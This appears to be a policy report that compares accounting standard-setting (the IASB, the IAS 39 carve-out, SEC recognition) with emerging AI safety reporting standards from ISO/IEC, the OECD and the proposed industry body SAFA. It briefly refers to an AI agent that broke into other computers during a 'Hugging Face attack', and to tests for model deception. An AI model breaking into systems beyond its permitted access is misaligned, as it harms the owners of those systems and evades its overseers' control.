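The foundation's case to governments is mainly about cost. A country that adopts the standards does not have to maintain its own, and foreign investors can read its companies' accounts and compare them with those of companies elsewhere. Companies that raise money in several countries can avoid preparing several sets of accounts. These claims come from an organisation promoting its own product, and the later discussion of enforcement covers studies of what adoption changed. Still, the reasoning explains why a small country would be interested, because writing and updating accounting rules is expensive and few foreign investors will learn a local set for a small market.

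The EU's decision to adopt the international standards mattered more than any other. A 2002 law required listed companies to use them in their group accounts from 2005. This brought in several thousand companies at once, in some of the world's richest markets, and made the IASB's standards a safer choice for everyone else.

Some of the largest economies have kept more control.

| Country | What companies use | How it relates to the IASB's standards |
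|---|---|---|
| United States | American standards, for domestic companies | Foreign companies may file under the IASB's standards |
| China | National standards from the Ministry of Finance | Close to the IASB's, with some differences |
| Japan | A choice of four sets, including Japanese, American and IASB standards | Voluntary use since 2010 |
| India | Indian Accounting Standards, phased in from 2016 | National versions of the IASB's standards, with changes |

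China's standards differ from the international ones in small but deliberate ways. For example, if a company writes down the value of a factory and the value later recovers, the international standards require the company to reverse the write-down. China forbids this, which removes one way for managers to move profit from one year to another. India has also changed provisions that it considered unsuitable for its companies. Both countries get most of the benefit of shared standards while their own authorities control the text.

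The number of adopters depends on how adoption is defined. In a 2024 news report, for example, Jones lists Japan among the places where listed companies apply the standards, but Japanese companies do so voluntarily.

The United States does not let its own companies use the IASB's standards. Since 2007, however, the SEC has let foreign companies file accounts under them without converting the main figures to American standards, provided they use the standards as the IASB issues them. Foreign companies listed in New York therefore have a reason to prefer the original text to a local variant, and to tell their own governments so. Similarly, if a large market such as California accepted a common AI safety report only in its unmodified form, developers would have a reason to oppose national variations elsewhere.

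### Where governments got their way

The EU decides whether to endorse each new IASB standard. It first rejected part of one in November 2004, in a dispute over IAS 39, which set out how companies value financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives.

European banks, particularly French ones, objected to how IAS 39 treated hedging. Banks lend at fixed rates for years and fund the loans partly with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. In practice, most of those deposits stay in the bank, so it manages the interest-rate risk on the whole pool and buys derivatives to offset it. IAS 39 did not let banks treat the deposits this way. They would have had to report changes in the derivatives' market value without a matching change for the deposits, so their profits would have swung even if the hedge worked.

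The European Central Bank and banking supervisors had a different complaint, that the standard allowed a company to choose market value for almost any financial instrument, including its own debts. If investors lost confidence in a bank, the market value of its bonds would fall, and the bank could record the fall as a gain. The supervisors did not want a bank's troubles to make it look more profitable.

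The European Commission endorsed IAS 39 without the disputed provisions on market value and hedging, a step that accountants call the carve-out. In June 2005, the IASB narrowed the option to use market value, and the EU restored that part of the standard later the same year. The hedging provisions stayed out, and European banks could go on using a version of the standard that existed nowhere else. The underlying problem was still open in 2025, 21 years after the carve-out, when the IASB proposed a new model for how financial institutions report the interest-rate risk they manage.

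The carve-out only slightly weakened the common standard. Most companies never needed the missing provisions, and the rest of IAS 39 applied in the EU as written. An AI standard could still work with a similar exception if the exception affected only a few developers or one type of risk. An exception to the definition of an incident would do much more harm, because every report depends on that definition.

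The October 2008 episode was a more serious threat to the board's independence. During the financial crisis, prices for many bonds collapsed, and banks that held them for trading had to report the losses at once. American rules allowed companies to move such assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, but IAS 39 did not. European finance ministers demanded equal treatment for their banks within weeks.

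On 13 October, the IASB changed the standard without publishing an exposure draft or inviting comments. The trustees had agreed to let it skip these steps. The amendment also let companies backdate the move to 1 July. Suppose a bank held bonds worth €90 million on 1 July and €70 million on 30 September. Under the old rule, it had to report a loss of €20 million for the quarter. Under the amendment, it could move the bonds at their July value and leave that loss out of its profits, unless it expected the borrowers not to pay. The Commission endorsed the change two days later.

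The board had a defensible reason, since American banks already had this option. But it had to act on a politician's timetable, and the 2004 carve-out had shown that the EU was willing to remove parts of a standard it disliked. A credible threat to withhold endorsement can therefore affect how a standard is drafted. The threat works best when the standard-setter needs the jurisdiction to keep using its standards.

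The constitution now lets the board shorten a comment period but not skip it. No crisis as bad as 2008 has tested this rule. In February 2008 the foundation began the review that led to the Monitoring Board, so the crisis was not the only reason for creating it.

In 2025, the pressure came from the United States. According to Thomson Reuters, SEC chair Paul Atkins told a conference in Paris on 10 September that the SEC had treated stable funding for the IASB as a significant consideration when it stopped requiring reconciliation in 2007. He warned that if the board did not receive "full, stable funding", one of the reasons for that decision might no longer hold, and the SEC might need to review it.

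News coverage tended to describe the speech as an attack on the IASB's sister board for sustainability. ESG Today's *SEC Chair Warns IFRS Foundation Over Support for International Sustainability Standards Board* reported that the SEC might reconsider its rules because the foundation had created and backed that board. Atkins's criticism was narrower in the passage reproduced in Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*. He urged the foundation to put financial accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues" and warned against using accounting standards to pursue political or social agendas, but the condition he attached to American recognition was the IASB's funding.

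A review could be costly for foreign companies listed in the United States, which might have to start reconciling their accounts again. The SEC can therefore put pressure on a standard-setter whose rules it has never applied to American companies. The SEC also sits on the Monitoring Board, but Atkins made his threat in a public speech about the terms of access to American markets. The SEC has far more power over those terms than it has in a discussion about trustees.

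This suggests that a government could stay outside an AI body's system and still influence it, as long as developers want to operate in that government's market. The speech also shows a risk of adding subjects. An AI standard-setter that began with catastrophic risk and later added discrimination or child safety might lose the support of a government that had accepted only the original scope.

### Who gains influence in private rule-making

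These episodes involve open pressure from powerful governments, but most of a standard-setter's decisions attract much less attention. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who influences those decisions at the IASB, and at ISO and IEC, which write most international product standards.

Büthe and Mattli distinguish two types of private rule-making. In the first, rival standards compete in the market until firms settle on one. In the second, which includes the IASB, ISO and IEC, a single body is so well established that everyone has to work through it, and they compete in its committees and consultations. Büthe and Mattli expected a country's influence in such a body to depend less on its economic size than on how well its domestic institutions fit with the international body.

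To test this, they combined case studies with surveys of companies in several industries in the United States and Europe. They asked the companies about their part in international standard-setting, such as when they learned of new proposals and how successful they were in changing them.

The results generally supported the theory. Firms did better when their country had a well-organised national standard-setter that could tell them early what the international body was planning and then present one agreed position. Early information helps because a draft is easiest to change before its drafters have defended it in public. Agreement also matters, since a committee that hears three different American views can choose whichever it likes.

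Different countries had the advantage in different fields. In product standards, European firms had national bodies that fed directly into ISO and IEC, while American firms had many competing organisations. In accounting, the United States and Britain each had an established private standard-setter that worked much as the IASB does, and French and German firms were in a weaker position. The United States was therefore well placed in accounting but poorly placed in product standards, even though its economy was the same in both cases.

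Surveys are limited evidence here because a firm can report that it had influence when the standard-setter would have made the same choice anyway, and firms that failed to influence it may blame the process. The data are also from before 2011, and the IASB's membership and procedures have changed since. But the evidence covers several industries and two quite different kinds of standard, so it is harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of accounting.

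If the theory holds for AI, a jurisdiction with one office that can speak for it would have an advantage, as the EU does with its AI Office. The United States has most of the frontier developers, but it has no federal law and three state laws with different offices, so its regulators might take several different positions. The developers also complicate the comparison with accounting. Most of the thousands of companies that prepare accounts need a national body to represent them, but a handful of AI companies can follow every draft and argue their own case. A country without a frontier developer or an organised national body would probably have the least influence.

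### Could AI disclosure grow as accounting did?

In *One Year Later*, O'Reilly (2025) argues that AI disclosure could develop the way American accounting rules did. Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher and co-director of the AI Disclosures Project, which studies what AI companies should have to reveal. The project reposted the 2024 essay a year later with comments on what it had learned.

His argument starts with the stock market crash of 1929. Many companies had misrepresented their finances, and the American Institute of Accountants, a private organisation, proposed a set of generally accepted principles. These recorded methods that businesses had already developed over centuries to understand and control their own money. Congress then passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies selling shares to the public to report truthfully, regularly and in a standard format, but left the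 details to the accountants. In 1973, the profession's work on the standards passed to the FASB. The SEC recognises the FASB's rules but does not write them.

O'Reilly wants AI regulation to follow the same order. Regulators would begin by requiring companies to disclose the measurements and controls they already use to run their systems, and companies would agree on how to report them. Auditors would check the private details, and the public could examine the rest. Over time this might produce what he calls "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". He thinks regulators who start from scratch may write rules that sound plausible but don't work.

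This has partly happened already, since California, New York and the EU based their laws on documents that developers were already publishing. But existing practice is a safe starting point only if companies measure the right things. A developer that has never looked for a danger has no figure to disclose, and a rule based on current practice would not require it to look.

The project's experience is also discouraging. In the 2025 comments, it acknowledges that it struggled to find a standard language for such a young technology and made little progress at first. It has since turned to telemetry, the logs and dashboards that companies use to monitor their software. Telemetry could show an auditor that a safeguard was switched on all month, but it is less useful for judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, which many of the safety tests are meant to determine.

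Accounting had two advantages that AI reporting lacks, and the simpler one is a shared unit. A bakery and a bank do different things, but both report profit in money, so a reader can add and compare their figures. Suppose one AI developer reports that its model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and another reports 12% on a different set. The second model may be safer, or its tests may have been harder. A reader also can't add either number to the result of a biology test to get a total level of danger.

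In accounting, everyone agreed to express items in euros but still fought over how to measure them under IAS 39. An AI standard-setter would have to choose the unit as well as the method. It might do best to begin with items that already have a unit, such as the number of days between discovering an incident and first reporting it, or the share of a model's safety tests that an outside evaluator ran.

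The other advantage was that investors wanted the information. Lenders and shareholders lose money if they misread a company's accounts, so they had a reason to demand comparable figures and to charge more to companies that did not provide them. Investors also give the IASB a way to settle disputes about materiality, because information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence their decisions.

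AI safety reports have no single reader of this kind. An investor in a frontier developer cares about an accident that would sink the share price, but much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who own no shares and never read the report. Insurers may come closest, since they pay for some of those losses and need to compare clients, but they would have little reason to ask about a catastrophe that their policies exclude.

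## International bodies that already write AI reporting standards

Several international organisations have worked on parts of AI reporting, but none has finished a standard for what a frontier developer should put in a safety report. The United States and China both take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, but its published standards mostly cover how companies manage AI in general. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a questionnaire that comes closer to a common safety report, though companies answer it voluntarily and the OECD does not check whether their answers are true.

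The case for using such bodies goes back at least to 2019, when Peter Cihon of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published *Standards for AI Governance*. Cihon pointed out that nominally voluntary international standards had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and led firms to accept real costs to meet environmental requirements. AI standards might spread the same way, with other institutions enforcing them in law or in practice. But he warned that AI standards work at the time focused mainly on market efficiency and ethics, and that the leading AI labs with safety concerns were mostly absent from the committees. Seven years later, the committees have published a lot, but work aimed at the most dangerous models has only recently begun.

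### The ISO and IEC committee

The committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42 for short), first met in April 2018, according to a history by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers. Some members are state agencies, such as China's, while others are private, such as the American non-profit ANSI. A regulator's influence on an ISO standard therefore depends on how its country runs its delegation, which may also include employees of the companies that will use the standard.

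An ISO standard goes through six stages. National bodies first vote on whether to start the project. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the committee's members comment on it. At the enquiry stage, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on a full draft. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If the committee then makes technical changes, national bodies vote again in an eight-week ballot before ISO publishes the standard.

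If 30 participating countries vote on a standard for AI incident reports and 8 vote against it, the draft fails because more than a quarter opposed it, even though the 22 votes in favour are more than two-thirds. Eight countries that dislike a definition can therefore block the draft, but neither the United States nor China could do so alone. Either could still ignore the finished standard at home.

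The United States, China and Russia were among the 25 delegations at the ISO/IEC JTC 1 meeting in São Paulo in May 2026. American and Chinese participation gives the standards body an advantage over the treaty route, since neither country signed the September 2026 appeal for a new international institution.

The United States also holds the main administrative posts. ANSI runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since it began and will remain chair until the end of 2027, according to ISO. American firms were poorly placed in the product standards that Büthe and Mattli studied, but in AI the country has had an early advantage in setting the timetable and agenda, though not in the votes. Outside organisations such as the OECD, the European Commission and MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, can follow the work as liaisons. ISO lists no frontier developer as a liaison,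 so a developer's engineers would normally take part through a national delegation.

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits by which a company controls the AI it builds or uses. A company can hire an outside firm to certify that it complies, whether it is a frontier developer or a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The certificate shows that the company has a process for finding and handling risks, but it doesn't list the risks that a particular model poses.

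ISO/IEC 23894, published earlier in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. According to ANSI's catalogue, any organisation can adapt it to its own circumstances. Two developers could therefore follow it and produce very different reports. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) lists danger thresholds and predefined risks among the features of developers' own frameworks, but neither ISO document supplies them.

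The committee, SC 42, had published 6 standards by December 2020, and ISO now lists 59 of the committee's standards as contributing to the UN's development goals. ISO normally sells its documents, which is awkward for a standard about transparency. Anyone outside the industry who wanted to check a safety report against an ISO standard would have to buy it unless ISO made an exception. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free to read.

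Of SC 42's work, a draft technical specification called ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 comes closest to covering the contents of a model report. A technical specification needs less agreement than a full standard. The draft covers how to assess the quality and safety of systems that take text prompts and produce text, using methods such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to ISO's summary, it will also include best practices for documenting the results.

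The part on documentation could be especially useful. Suppose two developers report that red-teamers failed to get weapons instructions out of a model, but one paid five people for a day and the other paid fifty specialists for a month. If both had to state how many people tried, for how long and with what expertise, readers could see the difference, and neither developer would have to change its tests. The draft's title refers only to "text-to-text" systems, so it is unclear how much the draft would cover an agent that runs programs and logs in to other computers, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack.

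SC 42 also has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. At this stage, experts explore a subject before members vote on whether to start a project. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit, leads the work, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He also edits the red-teaming specification, co-edits Europe's standard on AI risk management and has contributed to the OECD's framework. Having one person on all four projects should help to keep the documents consistent. It also suggests that few people have both the expertise and the time for this work, which would make hiring difficult for a new body.

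### Drafts from the United States and Europe

National and regional committees can write a standard first and then bring it to the international level. The INCITS committee coordinates the United States' contribution to SC 42. In June 2026, it invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write INCITS 594, a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI (ANSI, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

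INCITS 594 is much more relevant to frontier safety reports than ISO/IEC 42001. It covers only the most advanced general-purpose systems and names advanced cyber and biological threats as examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, also supports the project, and the Forum's executive director was due to lead a session on it at an ANSI conference in July. Cihon's complaint that the leading labs were missing therefore no longer fully applies.

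The call may not lead to a reporting standard, though. A risk management framework could include guidance on testing for biological threats but none on what developers should publish about the results. It would also be an American document at first. If the American delegation then offered it to SC 42, other countries would comment on a text that American developers had helped to write, and Büthe and Mattli's research suggests that such early involvement matters a good deal.

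Europe's counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, where delegations from European countries vote. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, due by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work, including letting the committee publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without a second ballot.

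JTC 21's standards are more closely tied to the law than SC 42's, because a company that follows one can be legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the EU AI Act. But they cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so even if JTC 21 had met every deadline, frontier developers would still take their detailed reporting rules from the EU's Code of Practice.

JTC 21 writes rules for companies, but more than half of its members came from companies or consultancies, according to a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying. This count cannot show that company employees influenced the text in their employers' favour, since national delegations cast the votes. But the experts who write the drafts generally need an employer to pay for their time, and a large company can send someone to meetings for three years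 more easily than a consumer group can.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The OECD's framework came out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 group of large democracies launched in May 2023. By December, G7 ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In March 2024, the G7 committed to monitoring how companies applied the code and called on the OECD to work out how to do this, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

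Governments commissioned this work, and an intergovernmental organisation carried it out with advice from a task force of 17 organisations. This is roughly the reverse of the arrangement in accounting.

The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|---|
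| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How does the organisation define and classify AI risks? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How does it protect unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Does it publish clear reports on what its systems can and cannot do? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Does it report information about incidents publicly? |
| Content authentication | 2 | Can users identify AI-generated content? |
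| Research and investment | 4 | What research does it support on safety and bias? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Does it prioritise projects that support the UN's development goals? |

The form covers many more topics than the American state laws, but its questions are about general practices. A developer whose agent had just broken into a logistics firm could fully answer the incident questions by describing its policy on sharing information, without mentioning the break-in. The first question also lets each organisation define risk for itself, so a reader can't assume that "high risk" means the same thing in different reports.

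Organisations must confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and update them at least every 12 months. The secretariat checks that each organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and provided working links. It does not assess the substance of the answers, and a place on its public list is not a certificate, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An organisation can lose its place if it is found to have given false information or acted against its own report. But these rules don't assign anyone to investigate, so the evidence would probably have to come from a journalist, a regulator or a competitor.

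Only organisations based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation, can take part. China is in none of these groups. This leaves out companies that publish particularly little. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the time of launch. (The companies could have run tests privately, and the review did not produce a comparable figure for American developers.)

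### What the first reports were worth

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the participants. According to Irfan (2025), in *OECD Report Finds Growing Transparency Efforts Among Leading AI Developers*, larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole, and tools for tracing AI-generated content were still rare outside some large firms. The OECD relied on the companies' own accounts, so the first finding could partly mean that large firms are better at writing such reports.

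The Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology published a more detailed evaluation, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, in January 2026. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. They received 110 survey replies from people recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. A survey of this kind can reveal problems but not how common they are. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail, and people reached through AI networks are probably better informed than most.

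Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study was published. However, some of its criticisms are of large developers, so it doesn't read as a defence of them.

Companies benefited mainly from preparing the reports, because they had to work out who was responsible for what, gather scattered policies and notice gaps. University of Tokyo researchers had heard much the same in interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, described in an OECD blog post whose title also begins *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many companies found the coordination between departments as valuable as the published report. A company could get this benefit from a private document, so public reporting has to be useful to readers too.

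The first reports were much weaker in this respect. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused more on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, or organisations that use AI. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which the company could later change or delete.

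Even detailed answers were hard to check. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the most publicly scrutinised developers gave less detail than they could have, and pointed to their own system cards and policies instead. The lack of detail was partly due to the form, because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking for specifics.

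*From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*, an OECD blog post by business authors, takes a more favourable view, treating the reports as comparable and likening them to the standard risk disclosures of large financial institutions. Brookings' reading of the reports makes this hard to accept for the first round. A bank's disclosures follow prescribed definitions, whereas two organisations answering the OECD's form might not be describing the same kind of thing. The post also suggests adding findings from tests of frontier models and progress on safety thresholds, which would bring the form much closer to a model report.

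The harder problem is that companies may not want comparability. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in June 2025, several participants strongly objected that simple rankings could distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part. Bogen and colleagues add that a company may resist stronger comparison if it would expose weaknesses. A voluntary body has to take such objections seriously because companies can stop reporting, which they could not do if a law required the reports.

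### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework on 28 May 2026. Only 25 organisations had reported in the first year, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called modest for a G7 project. The new version is meant to attract more organisations, especially small firms, and to make the answers easier to compare. Model developers, application developers and deployers now answer partly different questions. The seven themes remain, but several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*).

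Tick-boxes make it possible to count organisations' answers. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) looked at 31 reports filed between June and September 2026 and found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach, which points to a gap that many organisations share.

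A ticked box still shows only that a company claims to have a practice. OpenAI, for example, published its Frontier Governance Framework less than two months before the Hugging Face attack and could have honestly ticked the relevant boxes.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by the launch, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google and Anthropic, which both took part in the first round, are not on the OECD (2026) list, though they could still file a report. The list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Small organisations may well benefit from taking part, but most will never train a frontier model, and questions simple enough for a school to answer are unlikely to examine in depth whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

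At least 20 of the pledges were still outstanding at the end of September, even if every report filed by then came from an organisation on the list. The OECD's original deadline for inclusion in its next review was 1 September, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, but it now plans to include reports filed by 15 January 2027. Posts by Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo on 23 November and by Russo and Choi on 1 December give early results, but the full review had not come out by then.

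The new OECD form partly overlaps with EU law. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the two in June 2026, and *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the form's questions refer to matters the EU's rules also cover, an overlap it calls substantial. But only 58% of those questions, or about 46% of the whole form, align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements. A developer could reuse some of the evidence it prepared for the EU, but it would have to be careful about what it copied, because the OECD publishes every report in full and the EU's AI Office does not.

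### Drafting times and the pace of AI

The OECD has worked much faster than the standards committees.

| Document | Start | Latest reported stage | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Advisory group, October 2019 | Published December 2023 | 4 years and 2 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | September 2025 | Working group's draft, June 2026 | 9 months to reach this stage |
| INCITS 594 | Call for participants, June 2026 | The same | Unfinished |
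| JTC 21's standards for the AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | Missed the deadline of April 2025 | More than 23 months |
| OECD framework | G7 declaration, March 2024 | Launched February 2025 | 11 months |
| OECD framework 2.0 | Pilot open by March 2026 | Launched May 2026 | 16 months after the first version |

The comparison makes the OECD look a little faster than it was. The OECD based its form on a code of conduct that the G7 had already agreed, and the launch came 21 months after the Hiroshima summit. The early steps for ISO/IEC 42001 included a study of whether the standard was worth writing, which members approved in April 2020. The standard took 38 months from October 2020, when SC 42 approved the project plan. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the content, since an open question such as "how do you manage risk?" gives countries less to argue about than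 a requirement that an auditor can test.

The red-teaming specification is a better guide to how long a safety standard would take now. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project, lists 12 September 2025 as its start date. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a newly registered project. It might move quickly from there, since a technical specification needs fewer steps than a full standard, but the committee had not finished it in the time the OECD took to write most of its first questionnaire.

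AI companies release models far faster than any of these bodies write standards. The nine Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's review released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, an average of roughly 12 a month. At that rate, they would release more than 450 in the 38 months it took to develop ISO/IEC 42001. ChatGPT was released during those 38 months, in November 2022, and changed what most people meant by AI.

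ISO/IEC 42001 was still current when it was published because its requirements concern how a company is run. In a reporting standard, deadlines for reporting incidents would probably stay current too, while lists of tests would probably become outdated. How long a standard lasts therefore depends less on the number of new models released than on how many of its requirements are tied to what current models can do.

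Bogen and colleagues suggest combining a stable core with parts that the OECD can update separately. They also suggest that companies update their reports after major changes, such as a jump in capability or a serious incident, instead of on a fixed schedule. This would be a clear improvement for a developer like Anthropic, whose framework can change several times between annual reports.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose making the report itself a machine-readable file, with a version number and fixed fields. They compare it to a nutrition label. Laws would set the limits on acceptable behaviour, and a technical standard would define how a company shows that it meets them. As a precedent, they point to the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which became a common requirement in the United States without a treaty because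 government buyers demanded it.

A file like this would make changes easy to spot, including the unannounced revisions that Zhu found in safety frameworks. It would also suit Illinois, which already requires machine-readable risk summaries. But Wasi and colleagues chose fields for bias, energy use and the origins of training data, and left out the main risks in frontier safety reports, such as help with weapons or loss of control. Energy has an established unit, and measures of bias at least have published formulas. Frontier risks lack the shared unit that accounting has, so a drafting committee would have to agree on measures before adding those fields.

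## The industry's 2026 plan for its own standards body

The official committees could take years to finish a frontier safety standard. Three of the companies that would have to follow one, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to set up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write rules on incident reporting, among other things. The original idea was for the US government to oversee the body. The government's involvement then stalled, and many of the doubts about SAFA come from what the plan lost as a result.

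### From a federal watchdog to a private one

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed the plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that he wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

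The body would choose a set of capability tests and count any model that scored above a certain level as "frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States, whatever country it came from. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass.

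Reporting is a small part of this proposal. Hassabis mentions publishing model cards, which are much like system cards, among several good practices that developers would be "encouraged" to adopt. A review in the last month before release could also miss an incident during earlier internal testing, like the Hugging Face attack.

The timing helps explain why companies liked the idea. In June, a US export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios. OpenAI then agreed to offer its next model only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. After this, developers may well prefer a 30-day review with known rules.

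Days after Hassabis published his proposal, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported that White House officials were exploring a regulator for AI safety. They also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Accounts differ on why the order stalled. The Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk took their concerns about an industry-funded regulator to President Trump and stopped the plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays an account that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right, since Trump's advisers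 were divided. His chief of staff and treasury secretary often pushed for more scrutiny, while the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued for light regulation.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This detail comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by Li Jia (李) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that summarises reporting by The Information. If this is accurate, the companies wanted a federal body and ended up planning one without the government, so they did not set out to escape oversight.

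### What SAFA would do

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Reports of its name, its tasks and the candidates to run it rely on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the collaboration.

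SAFA would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing of models before release, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. For example, if two companies had each promised to test their models "regularly", SAFA could define that as every three months. That would make broken promises easier to spot and make it harder for companies to weaken their commitments in later versions of their frameworks.

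The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough expertise or money, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The group also had not decided who could join. It did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA's standards might apply to these developers later if their models became capable enough.

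No first-hand report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026. The three companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so they will probably have to choose their auditors before SAFA can set the qualifications for auditors.

### How FINRA works, and what SAFA lacks

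The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation, but federal law gives it much of its power. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join, so a firm that resigns in protest at a new rule generally has to give up that business. Members also fund FINRA through fees, which a large broker cannot threaten to withhold while continuing to trade for the public.

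FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules. If a broker lies to a retired couple about how risky an investment is, FINRA can investigate, bring the case before a hearing panel, fine the broker and bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC must also approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can change the rules itself.

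| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory under federal law | Voluntary at first, then a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | No fee system announced |
| Punishment | Fines, suspensions and bars | No US release for a model that fails, once testing is compulsory | No powers announced |
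| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight | None |

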